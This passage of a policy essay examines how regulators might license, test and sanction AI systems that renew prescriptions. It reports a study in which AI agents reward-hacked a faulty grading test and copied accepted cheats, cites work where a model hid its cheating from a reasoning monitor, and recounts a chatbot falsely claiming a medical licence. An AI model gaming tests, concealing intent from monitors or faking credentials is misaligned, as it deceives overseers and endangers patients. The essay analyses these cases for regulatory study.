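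Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. Once the rules apply, a company cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a $200 cap like the one in Doctronic's original terms would have no effect on that person's claim.

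## Can entry tests and standards of care be set for AI

Medical boards rely on examinations because a person's knowledge tends to come with other abilities. The US licensing examination covers only a small part of medicine, and it can't show whether a candidate will notice that a pill bottle belongs to someone else. But a candidate who answers questions about kidney disease correctly has usually also seen patients with it, and will probably cope with a related problem that the examination left out. Medical school and residency teach many of the skills that the examination misses. The result also stays valid, because a physician who understands drug interactions one month will still understand them the next.

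A language model's score supports weaker conclusions, because a model can learn to answer examination questions without being able to do the rest of the job. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing examinations. Mesko (2026) argues in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* that such results are weak evidence of how safely a system would prescribe in everyday practice.

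An AI model can be much better at one clinical skill than another, even when the two usually go together in a physician. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) tested an AI doctor on 254 invented cases in which it had to question the patient. The AI doctor got 91% of the diagnoses right but only 54% of the treatments. OpenAI's GPT-5, working from a basic prompt, scored 87% and 38%. Part of the gap may come from the marking, because two different treatment plans can both be reasonable. Even so, a board that saw only the diagnosis scores would have a poor idea of how well either system chose treatments.

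*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) warns that a model that scores well on a static test may still fail when it has to use tools, keep long records or hold a conversation. Renewing a prescription involves similar work, since Doctronic's software has to read a label, search a pharmacy network and question the patient.

Each update puts the AI's competence in question again. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 49% of a set of difficult cases, and its later model o3 correctly diagnosed 79%. A company could switch its service from one model to the other overnight, in either direction, and keep the same name and website. Smaller changes, such as a new instruction to the model or a revised drug database, can matter too. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Clinician's Veto* that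 performance figures from the time of release describe the model as its developer validated it, which may differ from how it behaves now.

### What the studies of diagnosis show

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, outperformed physicians by a wide margin in a study *Science* published on 22 October 2026. In the version Nori and colleagues described in 2025, a single language model simulates a panel of five doctors who rank the possible diagnoses, choose tests, challenge the leading diagnosis, monitor the cost and check the panel's work.

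The test imitates the way a physician investigates a case. The system or physician being tested starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders diagnostic tests. One model has the full case file and reveals only what is requested. Another model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, where four or more counts as correct.

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Physicians without references correctly diagnosed 22% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

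In *AI vs doctors* (2025), Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected that 21 generalists in an earlier version of the study had worked without textbooks or help from colleagues. The physicians in the new study could use references, which addresses part of this criticism, but they still worked alone, on cases that hospitals often pass to specialists.

The study provides little evidence about prescribing because it did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients. Its hard cases also differ from a renewal service's ordinary work. Every patient in them was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find disease in healthy people. A renewal service mostly sees stable patients and has to identify the rare one whose tablets have become dangerous, without sending everyone else to a physician.

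Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, tested OpenAI's o1 on records of real emergency patients. The model named the exact or a close diagnosis for 67% of them at check-in, more than 10% higher than two physicians with the same information, according to R&D World. The researchers also tested decisions about managing care, and the model matched and often outperformed doctors across the experiments, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But OpenAI had released o1 in late 2024, and newer models had already overtaken it by the time the study appeared.

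### Evidence closer to prescribing

Doctronic and researchers from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) compared the company's system with clinicians on both diagnosis and treatment in 500 urgent-care visits. A language model judged whether the system's treatment plans matched the clinicians', and human experts also reviewed cases. All but four of the plans matched.

Agreement with clinicians is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system and the clinician can miss the same problem. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* also reports that the system never invented a symptom or recommended a treatment that the patient's data did not support. This is reassuring about one kind of error, but renewing a prescription can still be dangerous if the patient's record is accurate but lacks an important fact.

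Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system at Cedars-Sinai's virtual urgent care clinic, where patients answer questions in a structured chat. When its confidence is high enough, the system recommends a diagnosis, prescriptions and tests, which the physician can see. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) reports that graders rated the AI's initial recommendations higher than the physicians' final decisions.

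In the study described in UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, the AI followed treatment guidelines more consistently than physicians did. Physicians did better when symptoms changed over time or the patient needed an examination. The AI's developer funded the study. Following guidelines consistently is much of what a renewal service has to do, so this result is more relevant to Utah than the *Science* studies. The result applies only to cases in which the system was confident enough to make a recommendation.

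LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm called daGOAT analysed laboratory data and prescribed an immunosuppressant for graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. A physician could veto the prescription. The trial is the closest of these studies to real prescribing because the algorithm could determine which patients took a powerful drug.

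Because physicians had a veto, any good results came from the algorithm and the physicians together, and cannot show how patients would have fared with the algorithm alone. daGOAT also dealt with one drug and one disease, using laboratory data, whereas Doctronic's list has 192 drugs and drug combinations, and its system relies heavily on what patients report.

People may not give a chatbot the information it needs. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would.

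The chatbots in that trial were older models, and the participants had to decide what to ask and mention. A renewal service can ask every patient the same questions, which should narrow the gap. But in 120 telehealth encounters described in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), primary care physicians still equalled or outperformed a newer AI system on every measure. Physicians' management plans scored 90% and the AI's 82%. With only 30 encounters in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Some of the largest gaps were in taking a thorough medical history, the ability that matters most when the software has no access to the patient's health record.

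*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical AI agents and found that most of the evidence still came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. A regulator deciding today whether an AI may renew prescriptions on its own would have good evidence that the AI knows enough medicine, but very little evidence about what happens to its patients.

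### How many clean cases are enough?

Supervised practice can supply some of the missing evidence, and both Utah's contracts and the proposals for AI licences depend on it. But serious errors may be rare, and estimating how often they occur would then take many cases.

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of renewals, and that the cases are independent of one another. The chance that *n* renewals in a row contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%, because a system with any higher rate would be even less likely to produce such a clean run. When *p* is small, the answer is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

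The last column of the table applies each limit to a service that handles 10,000 renewals a month.

| Reviewed cases with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Serious errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1 |

The first row marks the end of the first phase in Doctronic's contract, and the second marks the point where physicians start reviewing only a sample. The true error rate could be far lower than these limits, or even zero, but the reviews couldn't prove it. A single serious error would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a company would then need roughly 47,000 cases to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

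Legion's targets have the same weakness. Its system can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 cases, which is compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. Most disagreements are presumably harmless, but the targets treat them all alike, so a pass doesn't show how many are serious.

The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, 250 cases with no detected errors rule out only error rates above 2.4%. The formula also treats all patients as one group. If 1 patient in 100 has severe kidney disease, there is an 8% chance that a run of 250 includes none of them. Even if the run included three such patients and all were treated correctly, that result would be compatible with an error rate of 63% in that group.

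Later reviews accumulate slowly. Physicians would need two and a half years to review 30,000 cases if they sampled 10% of 10,000 monthly renewals, and five years if they sampled 5%. If the company replaced its model every six months, reviewers would see only about 6,000 cases from each version at the 10% rate. Finding no errors in those cases would rule out error rates above 1 in 2,000, and the count would restart with the next version.

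No board asks a new physician for 30,000 error-free prescriptions, so supporters of AI prescribing could fairly call this a double standard. One reason to ask more of software is that a single faulty version can treat patients across a whole state at once. But a regulator could choose a more modest aim and compare the AI directly with clinicians. If clinicians make a serious error in 1% of renewals and the AI is equally good, a trial would need about 4,900 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% threshold, that the AI is at most half a percentage point worse. A large telehealth company could run that trial in a few months.

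### Choosing a yardstick

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would first compare an AI's examination score with the human median. This comparison is easy to make because examiners already produce the median. But it no longer separates good systems from bad ones when a model can answer every question in MedQA. The median could still serve as a minimum, since a system that scores below it should not treat patients alone.

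The standard of the reasonably prudent clinician, which malpractice law and the Cicero act both use, suits prescribing better. It applies to a particular patient and covers the decision to refuse a renewal or order a blood test first. To turn it into an entry test, a regulator could mix AI and human renewals, hide which is which, and ask a panel of physicians how many fall below the standard.

The regulator would have to decide what the hypothetical clinician knows and has time to do. In Microsoft's study, access to reference materials alone raised physicians' scores from 22% to 36%. Utah's Office compared Doctronic with busy clinics that approve refills in batches. Some clinicians work that way, but the legal standard is a careful clinician, who might check the latest kidney test before approving a refill.

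Nori and colleagues ask whether to compare AI with one physician or with a whole hospital team. For a difficult diagnosis, the team seems fairer because a team would normally handle the case. For a routine prescription renewal, the natural comparison is with the clinician who would otherwise have approved it, working carefully and with the records they could normally see. An AI service that chooses to work without those records should not get an easier test.

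The third candidate is the best available AI system. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows why this would be hard to enforce. In 150 primary care cases, a system called Doctorina matched the reference diagnosis 82% of the time, compared with 57% for physicians. Four general-purpose models scored between 67% and 79%. Doctorina beat the best of them, Kimi, by 3.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 points worse to 10 points better. The study therefore couldn't establish which of the two was better, and a new model might overtake both before a regulator could finish a larger study.

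### When the human standard becomes too low

Given these results, a standard based on human performance may soon be too low. If an AI service normally makes half as many serious errors as careful clinicians, a bad update could double its error rate and the service would still meet the human standard. The additional errors would harm patients, even though the company already knew how to prevent them.

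American courts have occasionally demanded more than a profession's normal practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, even though the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Few other courts followed the decision, but its reasoning suits software, where an extra check can cost almost nothing. If other services automatically checked for kidney disease before renewing baclofen, a company that did not could hardly defend itself by arguing that a tired physician might also have missed the disease.

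Setting the entry requirement above the human level could also hurt patients. Suppose clinicians make serious errors in 1% of renewals, a new AI service in 0.5%, and the best AI service in 0.2%. Rejecting the new service would leave some of its patients with clinicians, who make twice as many serious errors, and others with no renewal at all. But once the best service is widely available and affordable, continuing to use the new one would lead to three avoidable serious errors per 1,000 renewals.

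A sensible rule would therefore use careful clinicians as the standard for entry and raise the requirement for services already in use. A new version should have to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Once a check has become cheap and common among competing services, regulators could also require it and set a deadline for companies to add it. This way, regulators would not have to name the best system.

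Good average performance should not be enough to pass an entry test or meet a standard of care. An AI service could outperform clinicians overall because it does very well with healthy 40-year-olds, yet still do worse than clinicians with patients who have failing kidneys or speak little English. Entry tests would need enough cases from each of these groups to measure performance separately, and ordinary supervised practice will rarely provide that many.

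### Checks that go further than a physician's examination

Tests designed for software can fill some of that gap. A regulator could create a thousand simulated patients who take baclofen, each with a different combination of kidney function, age and other medicines, and test the system on all of them in an afternoon. No board could examine a physician on that many patients with the same problem, and the physician would soon guess what was being tested. The tests should include cases that the system ought to hand to a physician, since it needs to recognise them.

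Simulated patients also need checking. Nori and colleagues used a model to hold the case files, and physicians who inspected 508 of its answers flagged eight as potentially problematic. Physicians also marked 112 diagnoses to check the automatic marker, which mostly agreed with them. A regulator would have to run similar checks on simulated patients who forget a drug, misread a label or lie to get a renewal.

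The questions also have to stay secret. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases while they built their system, partly because the models might have seen older cases in training. They have since published code that lets anyone run the test on a new model, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*. Open code makes results easier to check, but a company that can practise on the real questions may improve its model's score without making the model safer. An official test would need a private, regularly renewed set of cases alongside a public one.

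After a prescription renewal harms a patient, an investigator could test an explanation for the AI's decision by replaying the case. The investigator could give the same software the same information, then add a recent kidney test and see whether the decision changed. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, the investigator would need to repeat the case many times and count the failures. An investigator can't replay a physician's decision this way once the physician has heard about the injury.

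A decision can be replayed only if someone has kept the exact version of the system that made it, including any model from another company. The Cicero act would not always require this. A regulator could refuse to allow autonomous prescribing on a model whose supplier will not preserve old versions.

Stored cases would also make it practical to retest every update. Suppose a company has records of 30,000 renewals that physicians have reviewed. It could run the new version on the same cases and have physicians review only the decisions that changed. If 1% changed, they would review 300 cases, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. This would catch many new errors in a small fraction of the original review time, but it would miss any mistake that both versions make.

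Conversations are harder to replay than forms because a new version's questions may have no recorded answers. A simulated patient can provide plausible answers, but nobody knows what the real patient would have said. Old records also can't show what would have happened to a patient if the new version had refused the renewal. After a major update, physicians would therefore have to review a new group of real patients before the service worked alone again.

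Regulators can rebuild standard setting along these lines, but they would have to approve a specific version of an AI for a specific task, such as renewing blood pressure tablets for adults with recent test results. One examination could not qualify an AI to practise medicine in general. The approval would lapse when the software changed materially, and the company would have to show that the new version was at least as safe as the old one.

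## Does the threat of punishment deter, and whom

A company can pass every entry test and later skip a safety check to save money. Physicians face the same temptation, and the threat of punishment is supposed to keep them careful.

The threat of punishment deters only if the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a physician could earn an extra $20,000 a year by approving refill requests without reading them, and would lose $2 million in future income if the board revoked their licence. If the yearly chance of revocation were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $2,000, too little to deter a physician who cared only about money, and the chance would have to exceed 1 in 100 to do so.

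### How often boards punish physicians

Oshel and Steinbrook, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, counted 1,196 serious actions by US medical boards in 2023, a category that includes revocations, suspensions and restrictions on practice, but not probation. Boards averaged 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 licensees in 2021–2023, down 12% from 2019–2021.

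That rate counts a physician with licences in three states three times. *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) reports 1,082,187 licensed physicians in the country in 2024, which would make the rate about 1.1 actions per 1,000 physicians. At that rate, a physician's chance of serious discipline over a 35-year career is below 4%.

Most physicians never do anything that deserves a suspension, so these figures understate the risk for those who do. Hospitals and similar organisations had restricted the privileges of 17,054 physicians for more than 30 days, and state boards had taken some action against only 51.8% of them. Boards had acted against 54.1% even among 933 physicians whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety. Of the 9,837 physicians with five or more malpractice payments since 1990, 75% had never faced any board action.

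The risk also depends heavily on the state. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 licensees, North Carolina's took 0.64, Utah's main board took 0.37 (48th of 54), and Indiana's took 0.17. Pennsylvania's main board reported 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, although some boards report late.

Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think physicians behave 11 times worse in Ohio than in Indiana, so they attribute the gap in discipline rates to the boards and regard low rates as a sign of lax enforcement. But the rates can't show how well discipline deters, because a board that deterred misconduct perfectly would discipline nobody.

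Physicians may also fear the investigation itself. Nearly one in four physicians in a 2024 Medscape survey had been through at least one, according to *25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once* in Becker's ASC Review. Complaints had a small effect on dealings with patients for 38% and a large effect for 24%. A board can therefore influence physicians it never disciplines, though not always for the better, since a worried physician may avoid difficult patients.

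### Physicians who offend again

Discipline often fails to change the physician who receives it. In *Sanctions and Recidivism* (2007), Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred examined national records of board sanctions from 1994 to 2002 and found that physicians sanctioned early in that period were far more likely than their colleagues to be sanctioned later. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards consider revoking the licence of a physician who keeps committing lesser offences, especially after attempts at correction.

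Physicians who reoffend are those whom the threat of punishment had already failed to stop. Their records reveal little about the physicians who behaved well because they feared the medical board, and nobody can count that second group directly.

Whether punishment deters also depends on the type of offence. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* covers 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states, involving 6,655 offences. Negligence made up 28.7% of the offences, inappropriate prescribing 13.5% and criminal activity 9.0%. A physician who sells prescriptions can weigh the profit against the risk of punishment. The emergency physician in the North Carolina baclofen case had looked up the drug and thought it was safe, so a larger penalty would probably not have changed his decision.

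### Letters that changed prescribing

Two randomised experiments show that a letter can change how clinicians prescribe without anyone punishing them. *Opioid prescribing decreases after learning of a patient's fatal overdose* (Jason Doctor and colleagues, 2018) studied 861 clinicians in San Diego County who had prescribed to 170 people who later died of overdoses. The county medical examiner sent some of the clinicians a letter that told them of the death and gave advice on safe prescribing. Over the next three months, they prescribed 9.7% less opioid by total dose than the clinicians who received no letter.

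The other experiment involved quetiapine, an antipsychotic that physicians often prescribe to older people for unapproved uses. Adam Sacarny and colleagues (2018) worked with Medicare to send letters to the 5,055 primary care prescribers who prescribed the most quetiapine in the program. In up to three letters, Medicare told half of them that they prescribed far more than their peers and that their prescribing was under review. The other half received a letter on an unrelated subject. Prescribers who were told of the review prescribed 11.1% fewer days of quetiapine than the others over nine months and 15.6% fewer over two years.

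The Medicare letters made a sanction seem more likely, so fear may explain part of their effect. The medical examiner's letter contained no such warning, and its effect probably came more from the news that a patient had died. But in an earlier trial, a single letter to heavy prescribers of controlled drugs had no detectable effect (Sacarny et al., 2016).

These letters worked because a physician read them, remembered them and treated later patients differently. If a Utah patient died after an AI renewed their prescription, the named prescriber might have no control over the next renewal, so a letter would be more useful if it went to whoever can change the software.

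### Does the fear of lawsuits improve care?

Lawsuits change what physicians do, but the changes do not reliably make patients safer. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the US military health system, where active-duty personnel treated at military hospitals could not sue for negligent care but their families could. It found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the extra care physicians provide under threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to protect them more than their patients.

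*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), by Michelle Mello and colleagues, reviewed 37 studies. Most found no association between the risk of a malpractice suit and the quality or outcomes of care.

These studies mostly compare stronger with weaker liability, and hardly any compare liability with no accountability at all. Physicians also have insurance, so they rarely pay the full damages from a lawsuit themselves. Still, the human system offers little evidence that punishment alone keeps prescribing safe. Advocates of individual licences have a better case when they rely on training, professional duty and the power to remove a dangerous prescriber.

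### A deployed model has nothing to lose

For an AI model, *S* is zero in any ordinary sense. The model earns no fee from a renewal and has no savings, career or reputation among colleagues. The company pays any fine a regulator imposes on the service, and it loses business if patients stop trusting the service.

A sanction also does not change a model's behavior by itself. The model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed while it is in use. A public reprimand in July has no effect on a prescription renewal in August unless someone changes the software, its instructions or the information it receives.

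Developers can retrain a model after a mistake. They might collect unsafe prescription renewals that the model approved, give them low scores and adjust its parameters so that similar approvals become less likely. Researchers often call a low score a "penalty", but retraining corrects a model rather than deterring it. It starts only after someone has noticed the problem, and it doesn't change other companies' models. Deterrence is supposed to work earlier, and on people who have never been sanctioned. When North Carolina suspends one opioid prescriber, for example, others may hear of it and become more careful.

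Correcting an AI can work better than punishment, since one tested update can reach every clinic. But people still have to find the error, pay for the work and check that the update has not caused new errors, so the incentive has to apply to them.

### Can a model learn to respond to rules?

The counter-view is that a model does not need an income to react to a threat. Developers train models to follow rules, and models also learn from human writing about crime and punishment. A model might skip fewer checks if its instructions warned that auditors would inspect its work. A regulator would care more about that change in behaviour than about whether the model felt fear.

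*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence for and against this view. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 AI agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for checking their code was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. This is a form of reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

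In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Once that record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labeled "rejected". In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

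Vaid's agents may have learned how to cheat from seeing rejected code, whereas a physician who reads about a colleague's reprimand learns what to avoid. The agents faced a faulty test that failed every correct solution, and the rejected code showed them a method that would pass. The same cheat spread much further when it was labeled "accepted", which suggests that agents also treated acceptance as permission.

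The study did not test punishment in the full sense, because rejection was a label and no agent lost anything from it. The agents did programming work that included one deliberately faulty test, so the percentages cannot predict how often a prescribing system would skip a check.

Some of the results support the opposing view. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that training may partly explain the difference between models. But in another group's experiments, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

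Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

These models did respond to reminders of a rule, especially when nothing around them contradicted it. A renewal service whose agents share a log should therefore remove an unsafe approval from the log instead of only marking it as a mistake. It should also keep a copy for investigators and add an explicit instruction about the error.

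Penalties during training can teach a model to hide its cheating. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalise signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Similarly, a prescribing model that received a low score whenever its log lacked a kidney test might learn to order the test, or it might learn to record falsely that the patient had already had one.

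Training can make a model more likely to follow rules, but it cannot replace the threat of punishment for whoever decides how much to spend on training and checking the model.

### Moving the threat to the company

A company has income, property and a reputation, so the formula applies to it more naturally. A hypothetical service that renews 1 million prescriptions a year and must run a $4 safety check on each would save $4 million a year by skipping the checks.

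Suppose a company would gain $4 million by breaking a rule and has a 10% chance of being caught. To deter it, the fine must exceed $40 million, because 10% of $40 million is $4 million. But if the whole company is worth $10 million, it cannot lose more than that, whatever fine the law sets. Its expected loss is then only $1 million, so its owners come out $3 million ahead on average by breaking the rule. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

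Better detection solves this problem more easily than larger fines:

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to outweigh a $4 million gain | Can a $10 million company pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than $40 million | No |
| 20% | More than $20 million | No |
| 50% | More than $8 million | Yes |
| 80% | More than $5 million | Yes |

Software can make detection much easier. Suppose the company skips the check in only 5% of renewals, and each skipped check leaves a gap in the log. An auditor who examined 100 randomly chosen renewals would have about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one gap. The main uncertainty would be whether anyone audited the company and whether the company had falsified the logs.

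This is an argument for routine audits and heavy penalties for falsifying logs. In the example, if auditors inspected every company every year, a fine only slightly above $4 million would be enough to deter them.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic contains no fines, so its main threat is the loss of permission to renew prescriptions. For a young company, that could hurt more than a fine, because much of its value may lie in future business. But losing permission can't cost the owners more than the company is worth, so the owners of a failing company have little reason to fear it. Insurance requirements and penalties for individual managers could put more than the company's own money at risk.

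The sums also leave out honest motives. Many managers, like most physicians, would refuse to endanger patients even if it paid. The threat of punishment matters for the others, and for decent managers under pressure from investors to cut costs.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

In May 2026 Pennsylvania tried using its medical licensing law against the AI company Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The company also faced product liability claims in Florida.

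The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also said it held a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number.

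The state asked the court to stop the company from practising medicine without a licence. The state wanted both a preliminary injunction and a final order, according to the Shapiro Administration. The licensing law let it seek an injunction without showing that anyone had suffered an injury.

Security Boulevard's *Is My Robot Licensed to Practice Medicine?* reports that Character.AI defends itself by saying that its characters are fictional and that disclaimers warn users not to rely on them for professional advice. It adds that laws against unlicensed practice are difficult to apply here because they usually cover people, or companies acting through employees, and no employee wrote Emilie's answers. The same difficulty would arise with an autonomous AI prescriber, although a company that sells prescription renewals would struggle to defend them as fiction.

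The lawsuit had no obvious early effect on other companies. About a month later, a Spotlight PA reporter tried similar conversations elsewhere, and chatbots on five other websites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). But a month is a short time to change a product, and no court had yet ruled against Character.AI. The reporter also had no earlier test for comparison, so some companies may have become more careful without fully fixing the problem.

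Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. Families had also sued over the deaths and self-harm of teenagers. Pennsylvania's lawsuit was therefore at most one of several causes.

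Bankruptcy limits how much the threat of fines or damages can deter. US law generally lets a state continue a public-safety case against a bankrupt defendant, so Pennsylvania could still pursue an injunction. But states that win fines and injured families seeking damages usually have to claim the money through the bankruptcy, where there may not be enough to pay everyone.

The service may continue under a new owner. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the website, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The court had scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December.

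The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with claims against the old company will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, and the new owner could run the same models without the old debts.

Two days after Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, a group of state attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

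The collapse could still deter others. Investors who saw a well-known AI company fail after many lawsuits may demand better safeguards from the next one. But they may instead conclude that the company failed because it spent too much on development. Either way, a patient harmed by a bankrupt prescribing service would gain little.

### Offences that depend on what someone knew

Some of the most serious offences in prescribing law depend on the prescriber's state of mind. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court heard the appeals of two physicians convicted of unlawfully prescribing controlled drugs. It held that once a defendant produces evidence of authority to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the prescriptions were unauthorised or intended them to be. A physician who sincerely but wrongly believed that a prescription was authorised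 would not be guilty of that offence. But the more unreasonable the belief, the more easily a jury could conclude that the physician did not hold it.

Utah's pilots exclude controlled drugs, so they do not raise this exact issue, but a system that renewed opioids would. If such a system repeated the Bakersfield physician's opioid refill, it might process a record of the patient's recent overdose without any employee reading it or knowing about the overdose.

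Courts can attribute employees' knowledge to their company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. But neither method works when none of the employees knew anything about the patient.

Prosecutors might instead look at what the model wrote while it was deciding. That would be weak evidence of intent because, as Vaid notes, a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour.

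An offence that requires knowledge also gives managers a reason not to study the logs, because if they find a pattern of dangerous renewals, they can no longer plead ignorance. The law partly counters this incentive by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described such blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A manager who turned off error alerts after several warnings might meet that test, but one who never thought to set up alerts probably would not.

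Other rules do not require proof of intent. A malpractice claim depends on the standard of care, so the patient does not have to prove bad intent. Federal drug law can treat a first misbranding offence as a minor crime without proof of intent, which could matter if a pharmacy dispensed a drug on an invalid AI prescription. Pennsylvania's petition relied on what the chatbot told the investigator and did not allege that anyone at Character.AI intended those statements.

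Punishing companies without proof of fault can be unfair when nobody could have foreseen the error. Legislators could reduce this unfairness by applying such penalties to breaches of duties that a company can always carry out, such as testing each version before release, keeping complete logs and admitting auditors. An inspector could check all three without establishing intent, whether a person's or the software's.

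## What suspending or revoking an AI's authority would do

Suspension suits AI better than most penalties do, because it protects patients even when the prescriber has nothing to lose. But a suspension order has to specify who or what must stop prescribing. For a physician, that is one person, whereas an AI service combines a model, its instructions, a website and a company, and its owners can replace any of them.

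### How physicians lose their authority

State boards can suspend or revoke a physician's licence, and the DEA has similar powers over controlled drugs. According to DEA's *Administrative Actions*, it can suspend or revoke a registration on five grounds:

- The registrant materially falsified the application.
- A court convicted the registrant of a felony involving controlled drugs or certain chemicals used to make them.
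- A state withdrew the registrant's authority to handle the drugs, or recommended action against the registration.
- The registrant did something that makes the registration inconsistent with the public interest.
- Medicare or a state health care programme excluded the registrant.

The DEA normally starts with an "order to show cause", which requires the registrant to argue against the proposed action. The registrant can submit a plan to correct the problem, and the agency then decides whether to drop, pause or continue the case.

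The DEA can suspend a registration immediately if there is "imminent danger". It must find that the registrant has failed to meet legal obligations, and that death, serious injury or drug abuse is substantially likely without a suspension. Under the U.S. Code, the suspension lasts until the proceedings and any court review end, unless the government withdraws it or a court lifts it. The DEA can also limit an order to one drug, as the court noted in *Virtus Pharm. v. Garland*.

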